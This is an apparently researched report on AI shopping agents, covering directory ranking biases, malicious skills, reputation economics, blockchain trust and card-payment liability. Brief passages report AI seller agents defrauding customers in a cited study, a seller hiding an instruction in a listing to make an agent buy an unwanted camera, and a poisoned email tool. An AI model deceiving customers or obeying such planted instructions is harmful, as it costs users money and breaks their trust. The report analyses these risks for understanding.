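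A seller can also lose customers through an innocent technical choice. When Li and colleagues renamed the field for an email's recipient so that it seemed to ask for an ID number, five models from 2026 chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1–10% of the time. Presentation matters less when the listings give a model a better reason to choose. When a request included someone to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool.

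### Position and speed

Allouah and colleagues also built a mock store that showed eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row, though each preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5%. Order still mattered when the models got a plain text list, and telling them to ignore it helped little. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who had paid for a spot in the bottom row could have lost the advantage.

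Some weak models choose almost entirely by list order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose among real New York hotels. Five older or very small models nearly always chose the first one listed, so whoever ordered the list would have controlled 88–100% of their bookings. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, but their choices differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

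More recent models still have trouble when they must search for information. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models invented questions and a search tool. The first results page always held the same documents, but the document supporting a wrong answer came either before or after the one supporting the right answer. Models could take three actions, such as searching or opening a document, before answering. In a comparison test, they got all the relevant documents in full at the start. The table shows how much more often some models gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first.

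| Model | While searching | With all documents in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 points | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 points | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 points | +7.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 points | +0.5 points |

Opus 5 went wrong mainly because it stopped too early. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 43% of the time if it had not opened the correct document, and never if it had. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened the correct document, but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those cases. These were factual questions with very short documents, so the figures don't carry over directly to shopping, but they show that order can affect current models that handle a complete list well.

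The effects have therefore shrunk for strong models that see every option, but it isn't clear that they have for models that have to search. Comparisons with people are also mixed. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 17 models were more easily swayed than human shoppers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models, and less than in people. But according to the paper, even a slight bias could tip a large group of agents toward whatever topped the list early on. A directory that ranks by usage could create this problem, because the first tool to reach the top would get more use and stay there.

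Speed may matter even more than position. In the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, assistants searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an offer. They accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never the third, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some tests. A guesthouse dealing with such assistants would gain more by replying faster than by lowering its price.

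An assistant's developer could fix much of this with ordinary software that collects offers for 30 seconds before showing them to the model in random order. The 2026 experiments on lists didn't test offers that arrive one by one, so they don't show whether newer models are more likely to wait for later offers.

Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. With three well-chosen results, the best models came close to the ideal outcome, so a good shortlist is valuable and whoever makes it gains power.

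### What audits found in open directories

Open directories also contain malware. ClawHub lists skills, which are packages of instructions and code for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. That February, the company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked (about 12%) were malicious. It traced 335 of them to one campaign. Many were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions for users to install an extra program that stole their passwords.

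In the same month, Snyk, another security company, checked 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a similar site. It confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which would put them in at most 2% of the skills. The two companies used different samples and methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that ClawHub had become safer. Snyk also found critical security problems in 13.4% of the skills, though such problems can be accidental, as when a carelessly written skill leaks a password.

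ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three people had reported. This works quickly, but someone with four fake accounts could use it to hide a competitor's legitimate skill. ClawHub also began scanning every skill with the malware service VirusTotal, blocking those flagged as malicious and rescanning the rest daily. Such scans detect harmful programs more reliably than harmful instructions in plain English.

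Daily rescanning is necessary because a tool can change after it passes a test. In September 2025, Koi found that an unofficial copy of the MCP server for Postmark, an email service, had worked normally for 15 versions and then, with the next update, began secretly sending a copy of every email to an outside address.

Copies are harder to count than malware. The 169 tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of fields, which suggests that many of them were probably written independently to do the same job. A directory that deleted all but one would remove honest competitors along with the spam.

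### Why cleaning up favors large directories

As with email filters, a directory with many users pays less per user to find new listings, test them and handle complaints. If one automated test costs 20 cents, testing all 367,174 tools in Li and colleagues' data once a month would cost about $880,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of a cent per query for a directory that answers a billion queries a year, and 88 cents per query for one that answers a million.

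Usage data adds to the advantage of large directories. If one booking tool fails 2% of the time and another 4%, a directory needs data on roughly 1,100 uses of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A directory that sends each tool 10,000 users a month can collect that data in a little over three days. One that sends each tool 100 users a month needs 11 months, and by then either tool may have changed.

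But a small directory can specialize. Testing 2,000 travel agents once a month at the same price would cost only $4,800 a year. More data also helps little once it is clear which tool is better, so a medium-sized directory could rank popular services about as well as a giant one, though the giant would keep its advantage for rare requests.

The companies that make assistants may have better data than those that run directories. A company whose directory only returns a list doesn't find out whether the guesthouse existed or the guest enjoyed the stay, while an assistant's maker may find out both. Rothschild and colleagues expect assistants to write reviews based on how satisfied their users were, and they think services that attract early users will build up a lead in such feedback. The makers of popular assistants could therefore end up with the best rankings.

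### Sharing the work

Federated registries, which exchange listings, would make new tools easier to find. The MCP project's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, follows a similar plan. It checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a tool's name, and other directories can copy its entries and add their own ratings. This prevents a fraudster from publishing under Postmark's real domain, but a similar-looking domain would pass the check.

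The official registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the directories that copy its entries. Sharing listings therefore spares directories only the easiest part of the work, and each one still has to test the tools it lists. A directory that copies the registry once a day may also keep recommending a malicious tool for up to a day after the registry removes it.

Shared blocklists would divide the work of detection better. When one directory finds a malicious tool, all the others can block it with almost no extra work, as email operators did with their lists of spammers. This would have worked well against the campaign on ClawHub, since recognizing one pattern could have exposed hundreds of skills. It would work less well against an attacker who writes new code under a new name each time. Blocklists also would not help with exaggerated praise, which is too common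 and usually too harmless to justify removal. A mistaken entry would shut a seller out of many directories at once, so sellers would need a way to appeal.

Several competing rankers could work from the same listings. A seller who tuned a description for one ranker might do badly on another, and no ranker could charge much for a top position if assistants compared several. An assistant could take the top three results from four rankers, remove duplicates and show the remaining offers to its model in random order. The model would then read at most 12 offers instead of 100.

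This option seems the most promising of the three for keeping the directory layer open, but it depends on the makers of assistants, since few users would change the default ranker. New rankers would lack usage data. They could make up for this by sharing data with each other, but an attacker could then fake usage in the weakest ranker and raise a bad tool's ranking in all of them.

### Paid placement

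Rothschild and colleagues foresee paid positions. A dominant directory could also charge sellers for an endorsement, a place on the shortlist, or a faster connection that delivers their offers first.

Endorsements could be worth a lot. In the mock store of Allouah and colleagues, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. Wang found the same effect in four of five models, where the label cut a heavily promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points. A directory can therefore earn more by selling placement that doesn't look like advertising. Rules requiring directories to label paid listings in a form agents can read would probably help buyers, unless developers trained their assistants to ignore the labels.

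The value of a high position depends on which model is shopping. Buecheler and colleagues found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of a product's price with highly price-sensitive models. It was worth 14% with GPT-4o mini and over 80% with two weak models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a model in which position far outweighs price and quality. That now looks too pessimistic for a strong agent choosing from a short list, although it may still fit cheap agents.

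Position would matter even less if agents read every offer, as Xiao and Yu's results with full documents suggest. Whether they will depends partly on the cost. If reading an offer costs a fifth of a cent, an assistant could read offers from 200 guesthouses for 40 cents, which is reasonable for a $500 booking. But reading 5,000 offers for a $4 cable would cost $10.

An agent also can't read an offer that the directory leaves out. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Shop Direct program includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. No assistant will read all of them for one purchase, so sellers may pay to get onto the shortlist it does read, even if their position on that list no longer matters.

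Even an accurate shortlist can lead a person to a worse choice. In Guo and colleagues' model, an assistant always shows the two products that suit a shopper best. Some shoppers still end up worse off than without the assistant, because the price difference between the two stands out and they buy the lower-quality one. A directory could therefore influence a sale just by choosing which rival appears beside a product. In the model, this effect disappears if the agent makes the final choice.

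The assistant's own advice may be the most valuable thing to sell. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose among eBooks, some randomly sponsored. People picked sponsored books much more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search placements. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) adds that seemingly good recommendations can make people less inclined to look at alternatives.

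A registry that anyone can copy in full offers some protection against manipulation. An independent assistant could check whether a directory had left out a cheaper guesthouse, and the assistant's developer could switch to another ranking service if this happened often. The protection is weaker when one company owns both the directory and the assistant, because the company then sells placement and also decides how many offers the assistant reads.

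## Trust between strangers without an intermediary

Even an assistant that reads every offer can't tell which sellers will keep their promises. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this uncertainty can drive honest sellers out of the market, as well as cost some buyers their money.

Akerlof's example is used cars. Suppose cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows how good a car is, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. If that price is $1,000, owners of the better half keep their cars. The rest are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then keep theirs too. At any price, the average car on sale is worth only three-quarters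 of its price to a buyer, so no car sells.

Nobody gets cheated in this market, but buyers and sellers miss out on an average gain of $500 per car. Akerlof therefore counts the loss of honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty. The market would not collapse if cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners. Most real markets also have institutions that make quality easier to judge.

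### What an intermediary supplies

Akerlof's examples of such institutions are guarantees, brand names, chains and licenses. Chain restaurants are common along American highways, where most customers aren't local and don't know which independent restaurants are good. A traveler booking a guesthouse in Lisbon has the same problem. A booking platform can screen guesthouses, collect ratings, settle disputes, compensate cheated guests and hold the payment in escrow until the guesthouse delivers.

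Akerlof warned that institutions like these can concentrate power. In India, founders of new companies turned to established "managing agencies" because investors trusted the agencies' names. According to a survey he cites, the agencies came to control about two-thirds of the net worth of India's public limited companies. An open network of agents would need to provide the same five services without giving one company that much control.

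### When reputation is enough

Suppose a guest prepays $100 for a room that costs the guesthouse $98 to provide. An honest guesthouse makes a profit *h* of $2. A dishonest one takes the money and provides nothing, for a gain *g* of $100. If all future guests hear about it, the guesthouse never gets another booking.

The value of staying honest depends on a discount factor *d*, which is what a dollar from the next deal is worth today. It is below 1 because the money comes later and the next deal may never happen. Honest profits are worth *h* + *dh* + *d*²*h* and so on, which adds up to *h*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays if

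*h*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*.

If the guesthouse makes a $2 profit on each deal and could gain $100 by cheating, *d* must be at least 0.98. Ignoring interest, this means the guesthouse must expect at least 50 deals, including the current one. If its profit were $20 a deal, it would need to expect only five.

*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) uses an equivalent condition and concludes that repeated dealing alone is probably not enough for high-value financial transactions, because someone who handles a large payment could steal all of it but earns only a small fraction of it by handling it honestly.

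Smaller forms of cheating are easier to deter. A guesthouse that saves $15 by not cleaning the room makes $17 instead of $2, so it needs to expect only about nine deals for honesty to pay. But this works only if guests notice the dirt and report it, and later guests can tell their reports from fake reviews. Reputation also does little to deter a guesthouse that is about to close.

### Starting again under a new name

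A cheater can also return under a new name. Suppose this costs *e*, which the guesthouse pays when it makes its next deal. Cheating once then brings in an extra *g* − *h* today and costs *e* one deal later, which is worth *de* today. Honesty pays only if

*e* ≥ (*g* − *h*)/*d*.

With *d* at 0.98, *e* must be at least $100. If a new name is free, the guesthouse profits from cheating no matter how much it values its future, because it never has to give up that future.

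Honest newcomers have to pay this cost too. At a *d* of 0.98, a newcomer's future profits are worth $100 today, so the entry cost would take all of them. At 0.99, those profits are worth $200 and the necessary entry cost is about $99, which leaves the newcomer roughly half.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this burden in a model where players meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. In each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record behind a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time. With free names, they can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players take advantage of them. A player with a good record then has a reason to keep it.

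Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players and a small chance of mistakes, no other stable pattern of behavior does much better than dues. The more generous rule of trusting newcomers until somebody cheats would fail in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in nearly every round. If a share α of players leaves each round, dues reduce the group's gains by about α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would yield, which is 5% if a tenth of the players leave and 11% if a fifth do.

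Short-lived agents could struggle to earn trust. If an assistant starts ten helper agents for a few minutes and each needs its own track record, all ten are newcomers every time. Tying the track record to their owner avoids this, provided the network can identify owners.

Dues take different forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and people who traded cards online for the game Magic expected a newcomer to send the first card. At a *d* of 0.99, the guesthouse could pay its $99 in dues by giving up the profit on about its first 68 bookings. But those guests would have to pay after their stay, because otherwise the guesthouse could take the first $100 and disappear. The guesthouse would then have to trust the guests to pay.

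Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one lasting pseudonym per "arena," such as an auction site, much like the personhood credentials that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024. They concede that this would make the issuer a monopolist, and suggest keeping the price down by auctioning the right to issue pseudonyms, with fixed fees and regular audits. A wider arena would make a bad record harder to escape, but would also link more of a person's activities.

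### Deposits and the problem of judging

The guesthouse could instead put down a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, a cheater loses *pB* on average from a deposit of size *B*. Honesty then pays at least as well as cheating if *B* ≥ (*g* − *h*)/*p*, even if the guesthouse doesn't care about its reputation. With a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the deposit must be at least $196. With a one-in-ten chance, it must be at least $980.

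At 5% annual interest, locking up $196 for 30 days costs an honest guesthouse 81 cents, or 40% of its profit on the room. A guesthouse with 40 prepaid bookings would need 40 deposits, because it could cheat all 40 guests at once.

Mistaken judgments can cost far more. Suppose the judge catches half of all cheaters but also takes the deposits of 1% of honest sellers. Cheating now raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 49 percentage points, so the deposit must rise to $200 to deter it. An honest guesthouse then loses an average of $2 per booking to mistaken judgments, which is its entire profit.

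Friedman and Resnick note that entry fees need no arbiter. Deposits require one, which a guest and guesthouse on an open network could choose before the booking. But if a hearing costs $50, neither would request one over a $15 cleaning charge. An arbiter who depends on hotels for repeat business may also favor them.

### What a program can verify

A program called a smart contract could hold the payment instead of an escrow company, and release the money when it receives evidence that the seller has delivered. Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together.

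*Some simple economics of the blockchain* (Catalini and Gans, 2020) makes the best case for using blockchains instead of intermediaries. Intermediaries charge fees, see their customers' data and can refuse transactions. When all the relevant facts are digital from the start, blockchains let anyone check them at almost no cost. For example, a program can confirm that a payment arrived or that a digital token changed hands. Catalini and Gans doubt that this is cheaper per transaction than using a central intermediary, but they expect savings from competition and the lack of central control.

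They also stress a "last mile" problem, because connecting a digital record to events in the physical world remains expensive. Suppose the guest's agent reports that the Lisbon room was dirty and the guesthouse's agent reports that it was clean. Both reports carry valid signatures, so the program can confirm who sent them but not which one is true. Each way of settling the dispute has a weakness:

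- If the guest's word decides, any guest can stay for free by complaining.
- If the guesthouse's word decides, it can stop cleaning.
- If both must agree before the program releases the money, either can refuse until the other offers a discount.
- Photographs could show another room, or the same room on another day.
- A sensor in the lock can record when the guest arrived, but it can't detect hair in the shower.
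- An inspector could settle the question, but that would bring back an intermediary.

A vote among other agents would not help, because none of them saw the room and one party could control many of the votes through a Sybil attack.

Physical facts are easier to handle when they are cheap to record and hard to fake. Catalini and Gans mention diamonds that a company identifies by their physical properties, and contracts that pay out according to several independent weather sources. An assistant could use such a contract to insure the conference dinner against rain. But Catalini and Gans expect blockchains less to eliminate intermediaries than to change what they do and reduce their market power. People would still need someone to certify offline facts and handle unusual cases, such as a chargeback.

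AI may make disputes cheaper to judge. For a few cents, a model could read the booking, the messages and the photographs and suggest a refund, which would make small disputes worth settling. But a guest could use AI to fake a convincing photograph of a dirty bathroom just as cheaply, so cheaper judging helps most when the evidence comes from a source neither side controls.

### The cost of trust without law

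Budish raises a different problem with anonymous blockchains such as Bitcoin, which is the cost of keeping the record itself honest. Bitcoin's computers compete to add a new block of payments about every ten minutes, and the winner receives a reward. Budish's argument has three steps:

1. Competition for the reward continues until the computers together spend about as much as it is worth.
2. An attacker with more computing power than all the honest computers can pay for something, receive it and then erase the payment. The record is safe only if this costs more than the attacker could gain.
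3. Since the cost of an attack depends on what the honest computers spend, the reward for every block must be large compared with what an attacker could steal.

In Budish's main example, an attack lasts about 14 blocks and costs as much as the honest computers spend on 20 blocks. The reward for each block must therefore be at least 5% of the possible theft. Protecting against a $1,000 theft costs 2.5 cents per transaction. For a $1 billion theft, the cost rises to $25,000 per transaction, or about $2.6 trillion a year in total.

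Law is cheaper than a defense that must always match an attacker's strength. A bank can get by with a few guards because it can call the police and robbers risk prison, and the same police and courts protect many banks. Reputation has a similar advantage, since a cheater loses years of future profit while an honest seller with an established name spends little to keep it.

Budish allows for an important exception. If an attack made the attacker's specialized equipment worthless, it could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, which may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin. Ethereum, another large blockchain, switched in 2022 from relying on computing work for security to relying on deposits it can confiscate. But Budish and colleagues find that confiscation can reliably punish an attacker only under strong assumptions about the network. The attacker must also hold less than two-thirds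 of the deposits, because one with more would in effect control the decision to confiscate.

These costs apply to systems that do without law and known identities. Agents on an open network can instead use ordinary money and, on behalf of identifiable businesses, sign contracts that courts can enforce. Budish's argument is therefore a good reason not to build the whole network on anonymous trust, but it doesn't show that every trade needs a platform. The threat of a lawsuit is weak for small sums, though. The researcher from Toronto, for example, is unlikely to sue a guesthouse in Lisbon over $100.

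### What cheaper dealing changes

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will sharply reduce transaction costs, such as the effort of finding a seller, negotiating a contract and checking that the seller keeps to it. (One of the paper's five authors works at Amazon.) In markets like used cars, an agent could compare many sources and notice discrepancies that would take a person hours to find. This would reduce Akerlof's problem where the evidence exists and the agent can get it.

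Lower transaction costs can also make honesty more profitable. If agents save the guesthouse $3 on each booking and it keeps the savings, its profit per booking rises from $2 to $5, and it needs to expect 20 deals instead of 50 for honesty to pay. Better monitoring reduces the necessary deposit, from $196 to about $123 if the chance of catching a cheater rises from 50% to 80%.

But agents could also reduce the profit from honest deals. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to push markets closer to perfect competition by comparing offers more effectively. If that cuts the guesthouse's profit to $1 per deal, it must expect 100 deals for honesty to be more profitable than cheating. An assistant that always chooses the cheapest room could therefore weaken the guesthouse's incentive to be honest. Paying a little more to sellers with a good record would help, because they would have more to lose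 by cheating.

Another risk is that agents make complaints too easy to file. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI has made job applications easier to write, which leaves employers with more of them to read. Arbiters could face the same problem if every guest's agent asked for a refund after every stay. A filing fee, returned to guests who win, would discourage weak complaints but also some good ones.

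Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect of agents on welfare an empirical question, and the evidence on reputation is still thin.

### Reputation among AI agents

The condition for honesty assumes that buyers stop dealing with sellers who cheat, but AI buyers may not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where only the seller, an expert, knows what the customer needs. A mechanic, for example, can replace a part that still works, or charge for a thorough repair and do a superficial one, and the customer may never find out.

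AI sellers with no special instructions, or with instructions to be selfish, tried to defraud customers when they could. The AI customers checked whether the price was low enough but ignored what the seller stood to gain from each kind of treatment, which made them easy to exploit. Repeating the interaction didn't help, because the customers failed to discipline dishonest sellers. Letting sellers build reputations had mixed effects on honesty that were less stable than in experiments with people.

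The sellers' goals mattered much more. When the researchers gave them a concern for fairness or for the total benefit to both sides, dishonesty almost disappeared. But fair-minded sellers more often provided more treatment than the customer needed, and sellers who cared about total benefit attracted customers by charging ruinously low prices. A business could give its agent such goals, but a dishonest business has no reason to, and a stranger can't check whether it has.

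For ordinary goods, developers could partly correct the buyers' behavior with a fixed rule that an assistant never returns to a seller that failed to deliver. The rule wouldn't help a traveler who visits Lisbon only once, so assistants would also have to share their records and check them before buying. In the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated, most assistants accepted the first offer they received, so a seller that responded quickly might have lost few sales over a bad record. Neither the rule nor shared records would help a customer who never learns that a repair was unnecessary.

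### Deals that can do without an intermediary

Agents can safely deal directly when the seller has little to gain from cheating or a lot of future business to lose. They can often reduce the gain by splitting up the payment. Suppose a $100 order for computing time is split into 50 parts, and the buyer pays $2 for each after checking the previous one. A seller who cheats gets at most $2 before the buyer stops paying. If the seller's profit on the whole order is also $2, the prospect of about one more order is enough to keep the seller honest. A flight can't be split this way, because part of a flight is worthless to the buyer.

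| Deal | What protects the buyer | Third party needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data or computing time in small parts | Software checks each part before paying for the next | None |
| Weekly laundry for a hotel group | The supplier would lose years of orders | None, except perhaps a court |
| A room at an unknown guesthouse | The guest pays on departure, or someone holds the payment | None if the guesthouse trusts the guest, otherwise escrow and an arbiter |
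| A used car from a private seller | An expert examines the car before the sale | An inspector, and escrow if the buyer pays in advance |
| Car repair or medical advice | Licensing and liability, since the buyer may never detect cheating | A licensing body, a court or an independent expert |

Direct dealing therefore suits digital services and regular business suppliers best. It works much less well for one-time purchases such as trips, although travel is among the most common examples of what agents could do. For these purchases, an open network would need escrow services, arbiters and insurers that buyers and sellers could choose separately. Both sides would still have to agree on an arbiter, and strangers are most likely to agree on one they have both heard of, which favors large, established arbiters.

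## Payments, fraud and who bears the loss

Buyers who don't know a seller already have a widely accepted arbiter, because the companies behind payment cards decide who loses money when an online purchase goes wrong. Suppose the researcher asks an assistant to buy a $400 camera for the Lisbon trip. An ordinary card payment works like this:

1. The shop sends the card details and the price to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles card payments for it.
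2. The acquirer passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the researcher the card.
3. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment.
4. The issuer later sends the money through the network to the acquirer, and the shop receives perhaps $388 after fees.

A chargeback reverses the payment. The researcher complains to the issuer, which credits the $400 and classifies the complaint, for example as fraud or as goods that don't match their description. The issuer then recovers the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop along with a fee. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the shop has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss.

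Consumer law limits how much of the loss the card issuer can leave with the customer. The card network's rules determine whether the issuer can pass the rest on to the shop. In online sales, the shop usually pays for fraud, but the issuer pays if it confirmed the cardholder's identity at the time of purchase. Shops commonly request this check through a system called 3-D Secure, which may ask the cardholder for a code or a fingerprint. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that agents tend to fail this check because their requests come from data centers and they can't receive a text message or scan a finger.

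### Why losses bring control

Whoever pays for fraud has a reason to decide which agents may take part, and often the power to do so. An issuer can decline a payment, an acquirer can drop a merchant, and a merchant can refuse an order. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that some participants at a June meeting expected merchants, not consumers, to determine which agents can buy from them.

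But a party's control doesn't always match the losses it bears. A small shop pays for fraud and still has to accept its acquirer's terms. Visa pays for little of the fraud on its network, but it writes the rules that divide the losses between banks and shops, and it monitors how many disputes each shop causes.

A large shop might have to turn away AI agents whose orders are profitable on average, because their disputes could bring it into Visa's monitoring program. Suppose the shop earns $40 on a good camera order and loses $380 on a fraudulent one, including a dispute fee. If 6% of agents' orders are fraudulent, the shop still earns an average of $14.80 per agent order. But if agents place a fifth of all orders, and customers dispute 0.6% of the rest, the shop's overall dispute rate is 1.68%. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's program generally applies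 from 1.5%, for merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month.

### Three disputes over one camera

The table shows who usually ends up paying for the $400 camera.

| What went wrong | Card network rules | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its user | The user, if the shop can show that the order matched its listing | Usually the user | The shop generally has to take the camera back within 14 days |
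| A seller deceived the agent | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop can't pay | The shop, if the user paid by credit card | The shop, under consumer sales law |
| The agent was an impostor | The issuer if it authenticated the payment, otherwise the shop | The user pays up to $50 on a credit card and typically up to $500 on a debit card | The user pays up to €50, or more after gross negligence |

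In the first dispute, the researcher wanted a camera that fits some old lenses, and the assistant bought one that doesn't, even though the shop's listing was accurate. Chargeflow, which sells software for contesting chargebacks, reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. The rules don't set out a separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases.

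US law is similar. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a debit payment counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent access to the account, even if the agent then did something the consumer never intended. A credit card payment counts as authorized if the agent appeared to have permission, a broad standard that arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But Goodwin expects some disappointed buyers to claim that the shop didn't deliver what they had agreed to, and expects shops to bear the loss in practice.

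Regulators haven't yet applied these laws to AI agents, and lawyers disagree about the result. FBT Gibbons thinks consumers may lose the dispute rights they have for other electronic payments. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same debit rules. American Express avoids the question for its own customers by promising to cover mistakes by registered agents. It can do this more easily than Visa because it runs its own network and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

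EU consumers can undo a purchase more easily, since they can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. The researcher might have to pay only the return postage. This right doesn't cover a hotel room for fixed dates, so the researcher could still bear the loss from a misread booking in Lisbon. In November, the European Commission proposed letting consumers choose whether their agent must ask before every contract, only before those that meet set conditions, or never. According to Chargeflow, the proposal doesn't specify who pays for a disputed purchase.

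In the second dispute, the shop advertised a new camera and sent a broken one. This is an ordinary chargeback, and the agent's role in placing the order makes little difference. US credit card law also lets the researcher dispute goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. US debit card law and EU payment law have no general equivalent, so buyers covered by those laws rely on the card network's rules or have to pursue the shop.

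The harder case is a seller that hides an instruction in its listing that makes the agent buy a camera its user never wanted. The camera matches its description, so the user can't make the usual complaint that it was misdescribed, and Visa's rule makes the cardholder responsible for what the agent did. The user could argue that the seller's trick invalidated the sale, but would probably have to do so in court. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that it isn't obvious who should be responsible when a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending.

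In the third dispute, a thief's agent buys the camera with the researcher's stolen card details and has it sent elsewhere. The researcher is well protected. The US limits in the table, from Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), apply if the customer notifies the bank properly, and card networks often waive even those amounts. EU law requires the bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. An honest customer pays nothing if the bank didn't require strong authentication, meaning two independent proofs such as a phone and a fingerprint.

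The outcome is less certain if the thief takes over the researcher's own assistant. The bank then sees the right agent with the right credentials, and the thief's instructions may leave the same record as the researcher's. The payment is still unauthorized in principle, but someone has to work out who gave the order. In the EU, the bank might also argue that giving an assistant a password was gross negligence, which would remove the €50 limit. The bank would have to prove this, and it is unclear how courts would rule.

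### How the main schemes record permission

Many of these disputes depend on what the user authorized, so payment companies have developed ways to record it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates for the order and the payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an assistant could buy the camera while the researcher is asleep:

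1. The researcher approves a set of limits, such as a certain lens mount and a maximum of $400, on a screen that no AI model controls. The signed limits name the assistant's key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The assistant finds a camera, and the shop signs the exact order.
3. The assistant signs mandates for that order with its own key and attaches the researcher's limits.
4. The shop checks the order against the limits. The company that supplies the card credentials does the same for the payment.
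5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary software makes these checks, so an agent can't use persuasion to get around them. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting wondered what should happen if a user sets a £200 limit and the agent finds the product for £202. A shop that follows AP2 has to reject that order.

A mandate helps only with conditions the user thought to include. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that stays within all of its user's limits but books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The mandate would show that the user had authorized the ticket, even though no sensible traveler would have chosen it. Users could add more conditions, but then they would be doing much of the planning they wanted the agent to do.

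The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, gives the shop a payment token that works only at that shop and only for the cart's total. The AI model never sees the card number. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), the agent signs its requests to show that it has Visa's approval, which customer it is buying for and which payment details it will use. Mastercard Agent Pay issues a card token tied to a registered agent and records what the buyer intended.

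| Scheme | Who may join | Who certifies agents | Who bears the loss in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Anyone can implement the specification | Whoever keeps the lists of trusted agent providers that shops and banks use | Not covered |
| ACP | Anyone can implement it, but shops need a payment company that supports it | No common registry | The shop handles refunds and chargebacks |
| Visa TAP | Agents that Visa approves | Visa | Visa's ordinary rules, with the cardholder responsible for registered agents |
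| Mastercard Agent Pay | Agents registered with Mastercard | Mastercard | No separate rules published |

None of these schemes makes the agent's maker pay for a chargeback. A user could still sue the maker for exceeding its authority, and a large merchant could negotiate compensation from it in advance. Goodwin notes that smaller merchants are less likely to have the leverage to do this.

The schemes also overlap. Visa announced in April that merchants on its platform could accept payments started through TAP, ACP and two other protocols. An agent may therefore use an open message format and still depend on Visa's approval to complete the payment.

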